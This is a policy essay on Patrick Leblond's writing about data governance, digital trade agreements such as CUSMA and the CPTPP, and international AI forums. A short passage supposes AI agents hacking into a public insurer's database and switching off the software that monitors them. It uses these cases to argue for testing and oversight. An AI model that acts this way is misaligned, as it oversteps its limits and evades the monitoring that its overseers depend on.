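# Patrick Leblond on global AI governance and international AI cooperation

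## Leblond's work and the forums that coordinate AI policy

Patrick Leblond is a political economist at the University of Ottawa, where he holds the CN–Paul M. Tellier Chair on Business and Public Policy. He is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and an affiliated professor at the business school HEC Montréal. According to CIRANO, a Montreal research centre where he has been a fellow since 2008, he is a chartered accountant with a doctorate from Columbia and worked in auditing and strategy consulting before becoming an academic. For years he wrote about banks, the euro and trade. His entry in EUCAnet's directory of experts on Europe, *Leblond, Patrick*, lists an article on Europe's banking union (2014) and a paper on financial services under Canada's trade agreement with the EU (2016), and the first title on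 data dates from 2018. Trade seems to have led him to data. After Donald Trump's election in November 2016, he wrote a series of blog posts on the threat to NAFTA, the North American Free Trade Agreement. In September 2017, a month into the renegotiation, he and Susan Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University who studies digital trade, wrote a post on what the new agreement should do about data. Aaronson co-wrote much of his later work.

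### The texts

Most of Leblond's writing on data is policy work for Canadian officials, and much of it is short. These are the texts that matter here:

- September 2017: "NAFTA is the Wrong Venue to Govern Digital Trade", with Aaronson. This is a blog post for CIPS, the University of Ottawa's Centre for International Policy Studies.
- 2018: "Another Digital Divide", again with Aaronson, an article of 28 pages in the *Journal of International Economic Law*. It is the only item in this list from an academic journal.
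- September 2019: a CIGI policy paper that came out again the next year as a university working paper, Aaronson and Leblond (2020), *A Plurilateral “Single Data Area” Is the Solution to Canada’s Data Trilemma*. The "trilemma" is their claim that a country cannot have free data flows, strong national data protection and high trust all at once.
- October 2019: "Digital Trade at the WTO", a CIGI paper by Leblond alone. It concerns two trade agreements with rules on data, CUSMA (NAFTA's successor) and the trans-Pacific CPTPP. A scholarly book chapter on the same subject followed, *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO’s Digital Trade Negotiations* (2021).
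- September 2020: a panel for civil servants, which survives as a transcript in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020). Leblond speaks here without a script for part of the time, so the wording is looser than in the papers.
- 2021: a chapter on what data rules could borrow from international financial regulation, in an e-book from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, CEPR's *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*.
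- May 2022: a short CIGI commentary on a new American-led privacy forum, Leblond (2022), *Is the New US-Led Data Privacy Forum Just Another Noodle*. The "noodles" are overlapping digital trade agreements.
- November 2024: "Trade Agreements and Data Governance", an eight-page essay in a CIGI collection.
- August 2025: a submission to the Canadian government's consultation on a digital trade agreement with the EU, which CIPS published the following month as a policy brief, Leblond and Camilleri (2025), *Toward a Balanced and Inclusive Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement*.

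The last of these, a brief, is advocacy as well as analysis, since Mark Camilleri is president of the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association and Leblond sits on its advisory board.

Searches in English and French, including one for parliamentary testimony, found no article, interview or testimony in which Leblond discusses the OECD's AI principles, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the G7's Hiroshima process or the UN's work on AI. He may well have mentioned them in passing somewhere, but none of his CIPS posts from November 2011 to July 2026 has a title about an AI forum. The two most recent are about CUSMA and Canada's relations with the United States. The closest he comes is one line in the 2025 brief, in which he and Camilleri list AI governance, digital identity and financial technology as areas where Canada and the EU should collaborate. GPAI came up on the 2020 panel, but Aaronson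 raised it. Any conclusion about these forums based on Leblond's work is therefore an inference from his writing on data and trade.

### Data governance, AI governance and interoperability

Data governance means the laws, standards and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and move data, and on what conditions. For example, a pharmacy's loyalty card may record what each customer buys. Data governance determines whether the pharmacy may sell that record to an insurer or store it on a server in another country. A law that requires the pharmacy to store it domestically is a data localization rule. Aaronson's *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (CIGI, 2024) adopts a World Bank list of four data governance tasks: planning strategy, making rules and standards, enforcing them, and gathering evidence on whether they work.

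On a panel that the Canada School of Public Service recorded, Leblond sorted data into five kinds: personal data, confidential business data such as payrolls, public data such as a census, the signals that machines send one another, and the large aggregated sets that feed AI and analytics. The aggregated sets are usually anonymous, though he noted that someone who combined several of them might be able to identify individuals again. He also separated digital trade from data flows. A Netflix subscription, for example, is a sale of a service, and the data that crosses the border makes the sale possible but is not necessarily what the customer is buying.

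AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how AI systems are built and used. If a bank's software rejects a mortgage application, they determine whether the bank must tell the applicant that a machine made the decision, explain the reasons, or have a person review it. The case also involves data governance, because the software probably learned from the records of past borrowers.

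Interoperability is the ability of different national rules to work together, so that complying with one country's rules largely satisfies another's. A Canadian visiting France can rent a car with a Canadian licence, although the two countries have different traffic laws and driving tests. The EU applies a similar principle to personal data, called adequacy. Once it finds that another country protects such data well enough, as it has for Canada, firms there can receive the data from Europe without extra safeguards. Two legal scholars in Japan, Habuka and Socol de la Osa, compared the G7 countries' AI regulations in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* and found a high degree of interoperability among them.

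### The forums

Canada belongs to every forum described here, and none of them can compel a member to do anything. Under trade agreements such as CUSMA, by contrast, one government can take another before a dispute panel.

The oldest of the arrangements comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards. In May 2019 its members adopted a set of AI principles, the first that governments had agreed among themselves. They revised the principles in May 2024 to deal with generative AI, which produces text and images. Half of the document covers AI systems, which should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and privacy, be transparent, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for them. The other half advises governments on matters from research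 funding to retraining workers, and since the revision it has included a call for interoperable AI policies. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up, and by 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the EU. The principles are legally a recommendation, which carries political weight but no penalty. They matter mostly because lawmakers borrow from them. For example, the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's. The OECD's work on AI has also spread into narrower subjects. In September 2026 one of its working groups was writing on *The AI Wonk Blog*, where the OECD publishes on AI policy, about governments that let AI agents act on their behalf.

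GPAI began as a Canadian and French project. Fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020 to bring governments together with outside experts, who worked in four groups: responsible AI, the future of work, innovation, and data governance. It produced reports and pilot projects but no rules. The OECD housed its secretariat from the start, and in July 2024 the two merged their AI work into one partnership under the GPAI name. Six of its 44 member countries, including India, Brazil and Senegal, are not in the OECD, so GPAI gives a few large or poorer countries a seat they would otherwise lack. As of late 2026, it barely exists as a separate body, although the OECD's blog still carries a disclaimer on behalf of "the GPAI" and its members.

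The G7 is a smaller group, made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU attending. It has no permanent staff, and its agenda changes with the country that holds the yearly presidency. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to open talks on generative AI and to work with the OECD and GPAI, as the Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative AI* reported. These talks, called the Hiroshima AI process, produced two documents, which the leaders welcomed in a G7 statement (2023) of 30 October. The first is a list of eleven guiding principles. The second is a code of conduct that turns the principles into actions for companies that build the most advanced models, such as testing the models before and after release, publishing their limits, reporting serious incidents, guarding the models against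 theft and helping users recognise AI-made content. Under the eleventh action, companies should take appropriate measures over the data that goes into their models and protect personal data and intellectual property, but they are left to decide what is appropriate.

G7 leaders endorsed the whole package in December 2023, according to Rapson's *The G7's Response to AI Governance* (2024). Japan then looked for support outside the G7, and in May 2024 its prime minister announced a Friends Group, whose members support the principles and the code but did not write them. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* counts 49 countries and regions in the group, most of them OECD members.

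The code is voluntary, and at first no one could see who was following it. The OECD therefore built a reporting framework, tested it during Italy's G7 presidency in 2024 and opened it in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they handle risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including several of the largest American developers. No one audits their answers. By the June 2025 summit in Alberta, the G7 leaders' own interest had faded. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the summit. The process continues between summits through the reporting framework, which the OECD runs.

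Most of the world's governments have a full seat only at the United Nations. In September 2024 its 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that covers internet access, online safety, data and AI. In it they promised two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report on what research shows about the risks and benefits of AI, without telling governments what to do. Their remit excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss the panel's findings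 and compare their policies. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

A much less noticed part of the compact is closer to Leblond's subject. In it, governments asked a UN commission on science and technology to form a working group on data governance and to report back, with recommendations for "equitable and interoperable" arrangements, by the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. The UN has thus put data and AI on separate tracks, with different members and deadlines.

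## Why rules for AI depend on rules for data

The UN is not unusual in keeping data and AI apart. Susan Aaronson complained in her 2024 essay for CIGI that governments do so almost everywhere, although no one can build AI without data. Her essay is the fullest statement of the view that AI governance needs data governance underneath it. Leblond has made parts of the same argument, some of them with her. It runs like this:

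1. Developers build AI systems from data.
2. Much of that data crosses borders.
3. Countries govern data differently.
4. An international agreement on AI that ignores data therefore lacks a foundation.

Both authors hold the three premises. The conclusion is Aaronson's alone, and it is the part most open to doubt.

### From data to AI agreements

Few people dispute that AI needs data. Aaronson explains that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from two pools of data. One is data that the developer created, collected or bought. The other is scraped, meaning that software copied a sample of the web as it stood at one moment, and it is hard to tell whether that sample is accurate or representative. In *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO’s Digital Trade Negotiations*, Leblond mentions that Canadian governments may want to open more public data for training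 AI while keeping control of it. In *The Missing Pillar of Canada’s AI Strategy*, a commentary for the C.D. Howe Institute in Toronto, Sen (2026) argued that Canada has invested in researchers and computers but neglected its supply of data.

Aaronson and Leblond started their 2019 paper from the premise that Canada's population is too small to generate enough high-quality data for a data-driven economy. Canada therefore needs data from abroad and has to let its own data leave the country. Much Canadian data has already left. Balsillie School's *Canadian Data Protection and Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that American companies own the servers holding 92 percent of the data from users in the Global North. But no one knows how much of the data crossing borders matters for AI. Aaronson (2018), in *Data Is Different*, noted that there are no reliable statistics on which types of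 data cross borders or how much of it is personal. Trade figures are little help because most kinds of data flow involve no sale, such as when a company sends personnel files to a foreign branch or someone abroad uses a free email account.

Aaronson reached her conclusion by looking at what governments had agreed. In November 2023, 18 countries backed a non-binding plan for testing the safety of the most advanced models. UNESCO's members had adopted non-binding AI ethics guidelines in 2021. Neither text concentrates on data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned data 76 times but barely covered how to govern it. The draft digital trade text that negotiators at the World Trade Organization (WTO) settled on in July 2024 has the opposite gap, as it does not mention AI.

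She then suggested that without shared rules, developers would struggle to assemble accurate, complete and representative data sets. Their systems would have flaws, users would lose trust, and people might eventually turn to other ways of analysing data. Two years later, the last part of this prediction looks weak, since people have kept adopting AI without any such rules. The earlier part is plausible, but it concerns the quality of AI systems. It does not show that an agreement on something else, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, must fail because it omits data.

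Putting data first also poses a practical difficulty. On the 2020 Canada School of Public Service panel, Aaronson said that she saw no international consensus on data. If she was right, governments that waited for one before dealing with AI might wait a very long time. The G7 countries regulated AI without waiting, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa still found those regulations fairly interoperable.

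### Three data realms

Aaronson and Leblond (2018) argued in *Another Digital Divide* that consensus on data is hard to reach because the United States, the EU and China had each created a "data realm", a large area with its own approach to governing data. A realm is valuable for its size, because a company with more users can improve its services faster, and data from one service can help it build another. The three powers use domestic and foreign policy to secure these advantages. Other countries become rule takers, which follow rules that one of the three has written.

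Speaking to civil servants in 2020, Leblond placed the data realms on a spectrum. He put the United States at one end, which prioritises the free movement of data and relies mainly on trade agreements. He put China at the other, which regulates data independently under its Cybersecurity Law and controls what enters and leaves the country. The EU sat between them with its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Each power also tries to extend its realm. The United States writes its preferences into trade agreements, the EU uses adequacy decisions to draw other countries towards the GDPR, and China works through the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its overseas infrastructure programme. Leblond placed Canada somewhere between the United States and the EU and wondered how long it could stay interoperable with both.

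Support for free data flows has weakened since 2018. In November 2023, as Aaronson's essay recounts, the United States stopped supporting some of the WTO proposals on data flows because it wanted room to regulate its own technology giants. *Three Data Realms* (2022), a University of Amsterdam paper that compares the same three powers, treats all of them as restricting data flows, though out of different concerns.

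The groupings for AI differ slightly from those for data. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes three competing models among democracies: rights-based European regulation, the American preference for innovation and markets, and a middle way that began in Japan and that Canada adopted in its June 2026 AI strategy. Japan and Canada have no data realm of their own. If they can still develop a distinct approach to AI, then a country that takes its data rules from others need not do the same for AI. That would be some evidence that rules for AI do not strictly depend on rules for data.

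### The data trilemma

A country outside the three realms still has to decide what to do with its data, and Leblond and Aaronson describe its options as a trilemma. It can achieve any two of the three goals that Leblond names in his CEPR chapter, but not all three: free flow of data across borders, national data protection laws distinct from other countries' laws, and a high level of trust among individuals, businesses and governments. Leblond and Aaronson adapted this from a trilemma in finance, in which a country cannot combine financial stability, integration with foreign financial markets and purely national financial policy.

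Suppose a foreign company wants thousands of medical scans from a hospital in Ottawa to train software that detects tumours. (The example is not Leblond's.) If Canada insists on its own strict law and wants patients to trust it, it will probably have to give up the free flow of data and restrict the export of scans, for instance by requiring each patient's explicit consent. The foreign company then gets fewer scans, and if other countries impose similar restrictions, so do Canadian developers who need scans from abroad.

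Canada could instead keep its own law and let the scans leave freely, but this would undermine trust, for two reasons Leblond has given. In the CEPR chapter, he argues that a government that insists on both free flow and its own policies may have to accept weaker protection. On the panel, he said that even very good national rules leave people unsure what will happen to their data in another country. He cited American alarm over TikTok and Huawei as examples.

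The remaining choice is to combine the free flow of data with trust. Patients need not worry about where their scans go if the same protection applies everywhere the scans might end up. But Canada can then no longer set the rules alone. It must either adopt another jurisdiction's standards or write common ones with its partners. Leblond and Aaronson prefer common standards within a single data area.

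One objection is that strong protection produces trust, so the three goals are not independent. Leblond accepts the premise, since he calls strong laws necessary for trust in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions*. Protection can also help data flow. Ingo Borchert and Alan Winters, who edited the CEPR volume, cite the *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, in which the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American protection was too weak. On this view, a country with a strong law might well achieve all three goals.

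The trilemma holds only if the goal that conflicts with free flow and trust is for countries to make their own laws independently. In the 2021 chapters, the conflict comes from laws that countries develop independently of one another. In their 2025 brief, however, Leblond and Camilleri list "strong national data protection laws" as the conflicting goal. Their own solution contradicts this, because it is a group of countries with strong common laws, free flows and high trust. A country that joins the group gives up independence but keeps strong laws, so the earlier wording is better.

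Adequacy is a harder test even for the earlier wording, because the EU accepts Canada's privacy law although it is not a copy of the GDPR. The Global Solutions Initiative (2026) argues more generally that security, privacy and free data flows can coexist if governments regulate according to risk and make their rules interoperable. Leblond would probably answer that adequacy has drawbacks. The EU grants it at its own discretion, and he and Camilleri warn that Canada could lose it because Ottawa has repeatedly failed to modernise its privacy law. On the panel, he said countries in Canada's position are in a way forced to use European standards.

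This is a fair answer, but it turns an impossibility into a matter of degree. National laws can differ somewhat before data stops moving or people stop trusting the system, and the trilemma gives no way to tell how much. Part of the difficulty is that trust, as Leblond admitted, is probably the least well defined of the three ideas. He includes both personal privacy and national security in it. A patient who fears that an insurer will see her scans and an official who fears foreign espionage may need quite different rules to reassure them.

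Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University who sat on the same panel, doubted that countries should adopt common rules so soon. He argued that nobody yet understood data well enough, so countries should experiment at home and agree internationally only on a bare minimum. Leblond replied that others were already setting the rules, and that Canada had to decide whether to help write them or accept them. His reply is strongest for a small country whose companies need access to larger markets, but it does not resolve Haggart's worry that a country may commit to rules before it knows what it wants.

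### Text and data mining

Leblond's most specific proposal on training AI concerns text and data mining, in which software copies large amounts of material and analyses it for patterns. Leblond and Camilleri suggest that Canada and the EU consider looser rules for academic and non-commercial mining so that researchers can develop AI, provided the looser rules remain compatible with copyright law and international standards. They want commercial mining to be regulated carefully to protect consumers, privacy, competition and intellectual property.

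The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. A university could compile a data set under the looser rules and publish it, and a company could then train a product on it. Leblond and Camilleri do not explain which rules would then apply. Requiring a record of the data's origin, or provenance, would help because a regulator could trace the material back to the university. Tech Policy Press' *To Unleash the True Value of Data, We Need Better Governance* also argues that data markets need provenance rules. China already has local exchanges where companies trade data sets for AI.

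The case for common data rules is strongest for the scraping of copyrighted work. According to Aaronson, Japan and Singapore were so eager to encourage AI that they declared developers could scrape copyrighted articles. If Canada regulates commercial data mining carefully and Japan does not, a company can train its model in Japan and sell the finished product in Canada. The Canadian rule would then burden Canadian developers without doing much for Canadian authors. An AI agreement that covered only finished products would not address this problem.

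### Distillation and disobedient agents

Two problems help show how far data rules can go, though Leblond has not used them as examples. One is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but may find those terms hard to enforce against a company in another country.

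A model's outputs are data, so a data rule could determine whether a competitor may train on them. China's regulations on generative AI might already apply, since, as Aaronson summarises them, they require companies to use data and foundation models from lawful sources and to respect others' intellectual property. Governments could try to agree on whether outputs that a company obtained in breach of contract count as lawfully sourced. Privacy law, the subject of much of the debate on data flows, would contribute little because most of these outputs are not about identifiable people. A data area of like-minded countries would not settle the matter if China stayed outside it.

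Much of the work of preventing copying would fall to the companies that run the models. They can check who their customers are, limit very heavy use and look for patterns of questions that suggest copying. To require such measures, governments need rules on access to models. They would also need to test the distilled model, since they would learn little about its safety from knowing that it is a copy.

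AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are a harder case for those who put data rules first. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect statistics on health spending, and the agent breaks into a public insurer's database to get them. Data law can make the intrusion unlawful, set a deadline for telling the people affected and decide who pays for the harm, but it takes effect mostly after the agent has acted.

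An agent might also exceed its instructions in a way that involves no obvious data problem. For example, an agent told to make a program run faster might switch off the software that monitors its actions, without touching personal records or sending anything across a border. To prevent this, developers have to test agents before release, restrict what they may do and build monitoring that the agents cannot switch off. The Hiroshima code's provisions on testing and incident reporting address this problem more directly than anything in the trilemma.

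Data rules can govern what developers put into a model and which records the model may use once it is running. They can address scraped personal information, unrepresentative training data and leaks, but they cannot ensure that a model trained on lawful data will refuse to write malware or will stop when its user tells it to. Leblond appears to accept that governments need other tools too. He and Camilleri want a rule about the AI system itself, which would let authorities inspect source code and algorithms where there is discrimination, fraud or harm.

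Those who put data first can reasonably reply that an agent cannot leak records it cannot open, so control over data is also a form of control over deployment. Governments that sign away the power to regulate data may also weaken their AI policy, a danger that South Centre's *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026) raises on behalf of developing countries. And data protection law already has regulators who can give orders, whereas the international AI agreements are voluntary. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, the EU had not yet passed its AI Act, and the Italian authority relied on data protection law. That law allowed it to question how OpenAI handled personal data, but it would have needed a different law to address the risk that ChatGPT might help someone build a weapon.

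## What trade agreements can and cannot do for data and AI

A privacy regulator has only the powers its country's law gives it, and Canada has accepted limits on that law in two trade agreements. The CPTPP took effect in December 2018, after the United States had pulled out of an earlier version, and CUSMA followed in July 2020. In both, governments promise to let businesses send data abroad, not to make them use local servers, and not to demand a program's source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) as a condition of entering the market.

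### The clauses and their exceptions

Article 14.11 of the CPTPP, its rule on data transfers, allows a government to depart from the rule to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective", which the agreement does not define. The government's measure must pass two tests. It must not amount to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade", and it must not restrict transfers more than the objective requires. A law that kept health records out of countries without privacy laws would probably pass both. The same law would probably fail the first test if it applied only to foreign-owned clinics, and a ban on sending any data abroad would probably fail the second.

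CUSMA's Article 19.11 is stricter because a measure must also be "necessary" to achieve its objective. A footnote in the full chapter, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), adds that a measure fails if it treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border and this puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage.

| | CPTPP | CUSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting transfers | Article 14.11: allowed for a legitimate objective, with two tests | Article 19.11: similar, but the measure must be "necessary" |
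| Requiring local servers | Article 14.13: banned, with the same exception and tests | Article 19.12: banned, with no exception in the article |
| Software that the source-code ban covers | Article 14.17: mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Article 19.16: all software, and algorithms expressed in its code |
| Regulators' access to code | No express clause | Allowed for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
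| Orders to change code | Expressly allowed, if consistent with the agreement | No clause |

Neither agreement's data rules apply to government procurement or to information that a government holds or has someone process for it. It is unclear whether the CPTPP's exemption for government information extends to the provinces, which run most of Canada's public services. Leblond asked trade lawyers on Twitter in 2018, and the law professor Debra Steger answered that the exemption did not extend to them.

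The agreements differ most on localization. Article 19.12 is a single sentence in Global Affairs Canada's online copy of the chapter, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Leblond concluded in *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions* that governments could therefore require local servers only for work done on their own behalf. This is slightly overstated, because CUSMA's general exceptions, in Article 32.1, also apply to the digital chapter. They come from the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a WTO treaty, and cover measures necessary to enforce privacy laws. *How Canada Surrendered Policy Flexibility for Data Localization Rules in the USMCA* (2018) supposes that Canadian negotiators were relying on these exceptions to save local-storage laws in British Columbia and Nova Scotia. But Andrew Mitchell and Neha Mishra, legal scholars whom Leblond cites, doubt that the GATS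 exceptions are broad enough to address trust in the internet.

### A loan-scoring system

Suppose an American company sells Canadian lenders an AI system that scores loan applicants. A Canadian regulator suspects that the system marks down people from certain neighbourhoods. The regulator wants to inspect the code and to keep the applicants' data in Canada.

A regulator can probably get a vendor's source code, because Article 19.16(2) of CUSMA lets it demand the code for a specific examination, provided it guards against leaks. Leblond considers CUSMA better than the CPTPP on this point. The regulator probably cannot make every vendor hand over its code before selling in Canada. Writing in Policy Options, Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, objects that regulators can act only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. But Article 19.16(2) mentions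 neither harm nor a complaint, so a regulator might be able to pick out one system for a routine inspection. He is right, though, that Canada would struggle to defend a standing duty on all vendors.

The code may be of little use to the regulator, because a modern AI system's behaviour depends largely on its model weights, the numbers it learned in training. CUSMA's ban covers source code and any algorithm expressed in it, and the agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps". It is unclear whether weights fall under either term. If they do not, the source-code article does not stop Canada from demanding them under its own law. The regulator could also test the system without the code, by submitting invented applications that differ only in the address and comparing the scores.

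If the test reveals bias, the regulator will want to order the vendor to fix it. CUSMA lacks the CPTPP's clause allowing governments to require changes to code, so Leblond warns that another government could challenge such an order as protectionist. The risk seems small if Canadian vendors face the same order, since CUSMA's Article 19.16 bans demands for access to code but does not mention changes to it.

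Keeping the data in Canada is harder. If the regulator forbids the vendor to send it abroad, Canada has to show under Article 19.11 that the ban is necessary. The vendor would answer that Canadian privacy law already holds companies responsible for data they export, and that encryption would protect applicants just as well. If the regulator requires a Canadian server, even for a backup copy, the requirement conflicts with Article 19.12, and Canada could rely only on the general exceptions. Against a Japanese vendor, Canada could defend either rule under the CPTPP's exception for a "legitimate public policy objective".

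The answer also depends on the kind of company. The transfer and server rules protect a "covered person", and CUSMA's definition excludes financial firms covered by its financial services chapter. If the American company is a regulated lender, that chapter applies instead. It bans local-server requirements as long as Canada's financial regulators have immediate and continuing access to the data. If the company is scoring applicants for a federal loan programme, Ottawa can require the data to stay in Canada, because the company is processing it on the government's behalf.

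### Who interprets the exceptions

Leblond's main objection is that Canada cannot know in advance which data rules its trade obligations allow. He made the argument in his 2019 CIGI paper, "Digital Trade at the WTO", and in the 2021 chapter that draws on it. In April 2019 Canada's privacy commissioner proposed that companies obtain people's consent before sending their data abroad. The commissioner's office believed this was compatible with Canada's trade obligations, but Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was less certain. Canadian law had long protected exported data by holding the exporter accountable, so a trade panel might find that a consent rule restricted transfers more than privacy required. The office played down the idea two months later, after the government published its Digital Charter, and no panel considered it.

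Leblond also worried about private companies that hold data critical to national security. CUSMA would technically oblige Canada to let them store it in the United States, where the American government might access it. This example is weaker because CUSMA has a separate exception for essential security that would probably apply.

Leblond disliked leaving such decisions to "unelected and unaccountable individuals" on dispute panels. He thought the agreements themselves could lose public support if the panels struck down rules that people relied on for trust.

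Leblond later also doubted that CUSMA was strong enough to stop national, provincial and state laws from obstructing data flows, in *The USMCA and digital trade in North America* (2022), a paper for the Brookings Institution. In 2025, Leblond and Camilleri warned that a panel might read the exceptions so narrowly that Canada could not regulate, or so broadly that governments could block data almost at will. Both risks come from vague wording, but the first calls for more explicit permission to regulate and the second for tighter limits on that permission.

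Bob Fay edited the collection containing Leblond's 2024 essay, "Trade Agreements and Data Governance", and introduced it in Tech Policy Press. He criticised trade agreements for leaving too much room for interpretation and suggested that new international institutions may be needed. Leblond and Camilleri cite the essay in support of a single data area.

In *After USTR's move, global governance of digital trade is fraught with unknowns*, written in late 2023, Leblond asked why no government had launched a dispute over the binding rules of a digital trade agreement even as digital barriers multiplied. He raised the possibility that businesses could not keep up with the rules and that governments wanted to preserve their freedom to regulate.

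Trade rules can still affect policy without a ruling. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives notes that American and Canadian chambers of commerce declared Canada's digital services tax a breach of CUSMA. Canada then withdrew the tax under American pressure, before any panel had ruled. A plausible complaint from Washington may be enough to change policy in a country so dependent on the American market.

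Leblond's own criticism still partly applies to the 2025 brief. It proposes that Canada and the EU prohibit "unjustified" data localization, but it does not define the word or specify who would apply it. It uses the same phrase to describe what the CPTPP and CUSMA already do. A panel would still have to decide which localization measures are unjustified.

The brief does better on source code. It specifies the grounds for access and calls for exceptions that are clear from the start, with legal oversight to prevent abuse. One of the grounds, "harm", is still broad, but a regulator investigating a biased loan system would know whether it had grounds for access.

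CUSMA uses a more exact method in an annex, where the three countries agree that a named American law against online sex trafficking counts as necessary to protect public morals. Canada and the EU could list their privacy laws and AI audit rules in the same way. A panel would then have much less to interpret, but they would have to update the list whenever the laws changed.

### The WTO talks

In 2021 Leblond's larger concern was that CUSMA's clauses would spread. In January 2019, WTO members had announced talks on electronic commerce, and three months later the main powers submitted proposals. China's proposal left out data flows. The EU wanted data to flow freely but would let each member protect privacy as it saw fit. The United States largely copied CUSMA, including a statement that limits on personal data transfers should be "necessary and proportionate to the risks presented". If the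 American text had prevailed, many more countries would have faced the same uncertainty as Canada. Leblond wanted the WTO to leave data flows alone, as it does with capital flows, and a separate body to set the standards.

In late 2023, the United States dropped its support for the proposals on data flows and source code. Leblond predicted that this would make an agreement more likely but ineffective at promoting digital trade. The draft agreement of July 2024 has no rules on free data flows, data localization or source code.

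Even that text has been difficult to adopt. In March 2026 Brazil and Turkey blocked the renewal of the WTO's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which had been in place since 1998. According to *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, 67 members adopted an interim pathway towards an e-commerce agreement. The CPTPP and CUSMA have their own bans on such duties, so their members still cannot charge them to one another.

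In 2021 Leblond feared that the WTO would copy the CPTPP, but the reverse may now happen. PECC (2025), a report by a network of Asia-Pacific trade experts, recommends using the WTO text as a baseline for updating the CPTPP. It also recommends that the updated chapter cover data sharing and AI governance.

### The digital noodle bowl

Because the WTO text leaves out data flows, the rules on them remain scattered among smaller agreements. Leblond calls the result a "digital noodle bowl". In *Governing International Digital Trade*, Leblond (2023) credits the phrase to the trade specialist Stephanie Honey. Honey (2023) modelled it on the "spaghetti bowl", the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's name for overlapping trade agreements. Leblond explains that noodles replaced spaghetti because the Indo-Pacific is the centre of digital trade deals.

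Canada belongs to the CPTPP, CUSMA and the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which promotes privacy certificates for companies. It has also sought to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore created.

A ten-person firm selling appointment software to clinics in Canada, Japan and France would have to find out which privacy law applies in each country, how it may transfer patients' data and whether a certificate would help. A firm of ten thousand would have to answer the same questions, but it has a legal department and can spread the cost over far more sales. This is why Leblond and Camilleri expect the noodle bowl to hurt small firms most.

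Their evidence is thin, and they give no estimate of the costs. In his 2023 article, Leblond quotes a letter in which groups representing start-ups and small businesses told Washington that they could not absorb the cost of data localization as large companies can. But the groups were lobbying, and their letter was more about barriers to data than overlapping agreements. Few firms of any size had obtained certificates. When Leblond wrote about the privacy forum in 2022, only 49 companies held one under the system the forum was meant to promote.

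The metaphor also obscures a difference between digital trade agreements (the noodles) and tariff agreements (the spaghetti). An exporter that wants a lower tariff has to work out which agreement's rules its goods satisfy. Digital trade agreements mostly bind governments, while firms deal with the national laws that those agreements fail to reconcile. The overlap is more of a problem for officials, who have to satisfy the strictest agreement. For example, the CPTPP might allow Canada to require local storage of loan data for a legitimate objective. But if Canada applied the rule to an American vendor, it would also have to defend the rule under CUSMA.

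### The CUSMA review

Supporters of CUSMA's digital chapter say it has worked. CSIS's *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* argues that the ban on forced localization let Canadian and Mexican firms use regional cloud services without building costly data centres at home, and that reopening the chapter would unsettle companies that have relied on it to invest. CSIS would keep the text and add a side letter on AI, with common definitions of risk and mutual recognition of safety standards. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago*, Balbontin (2026) wants to close loopholes that still permit localization.

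Estimates of North America's cross-border digital trade vary widely, and none shows how much of it the chapter created, since companies would have sold online without it. CSIS values this trade at more than $250 billion a year, while Brookings' *Strengthening North America's digital competitiveness through cybersecurity and SME inclusion* (2026) puts it above $1.5 trillion. Leblond's 2022 estimate, for goods and services ordered online, was up to $250 billion, but he had to assume that about a tenth of online orders crossed a border. The argument that the chapter gives companies certainty is stronger, because they can plan around a rule even if no one can measure its effect.

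Leblond is closer to the chapter's supporters than his 2021 criticism suggests. In the Brookings paper, he called the chapter the most advanced of its kind and proposed a North American Digital Trade Council to build on it. He repeated the proposal in his strategy for Canada (University of Ottawa, 2022).

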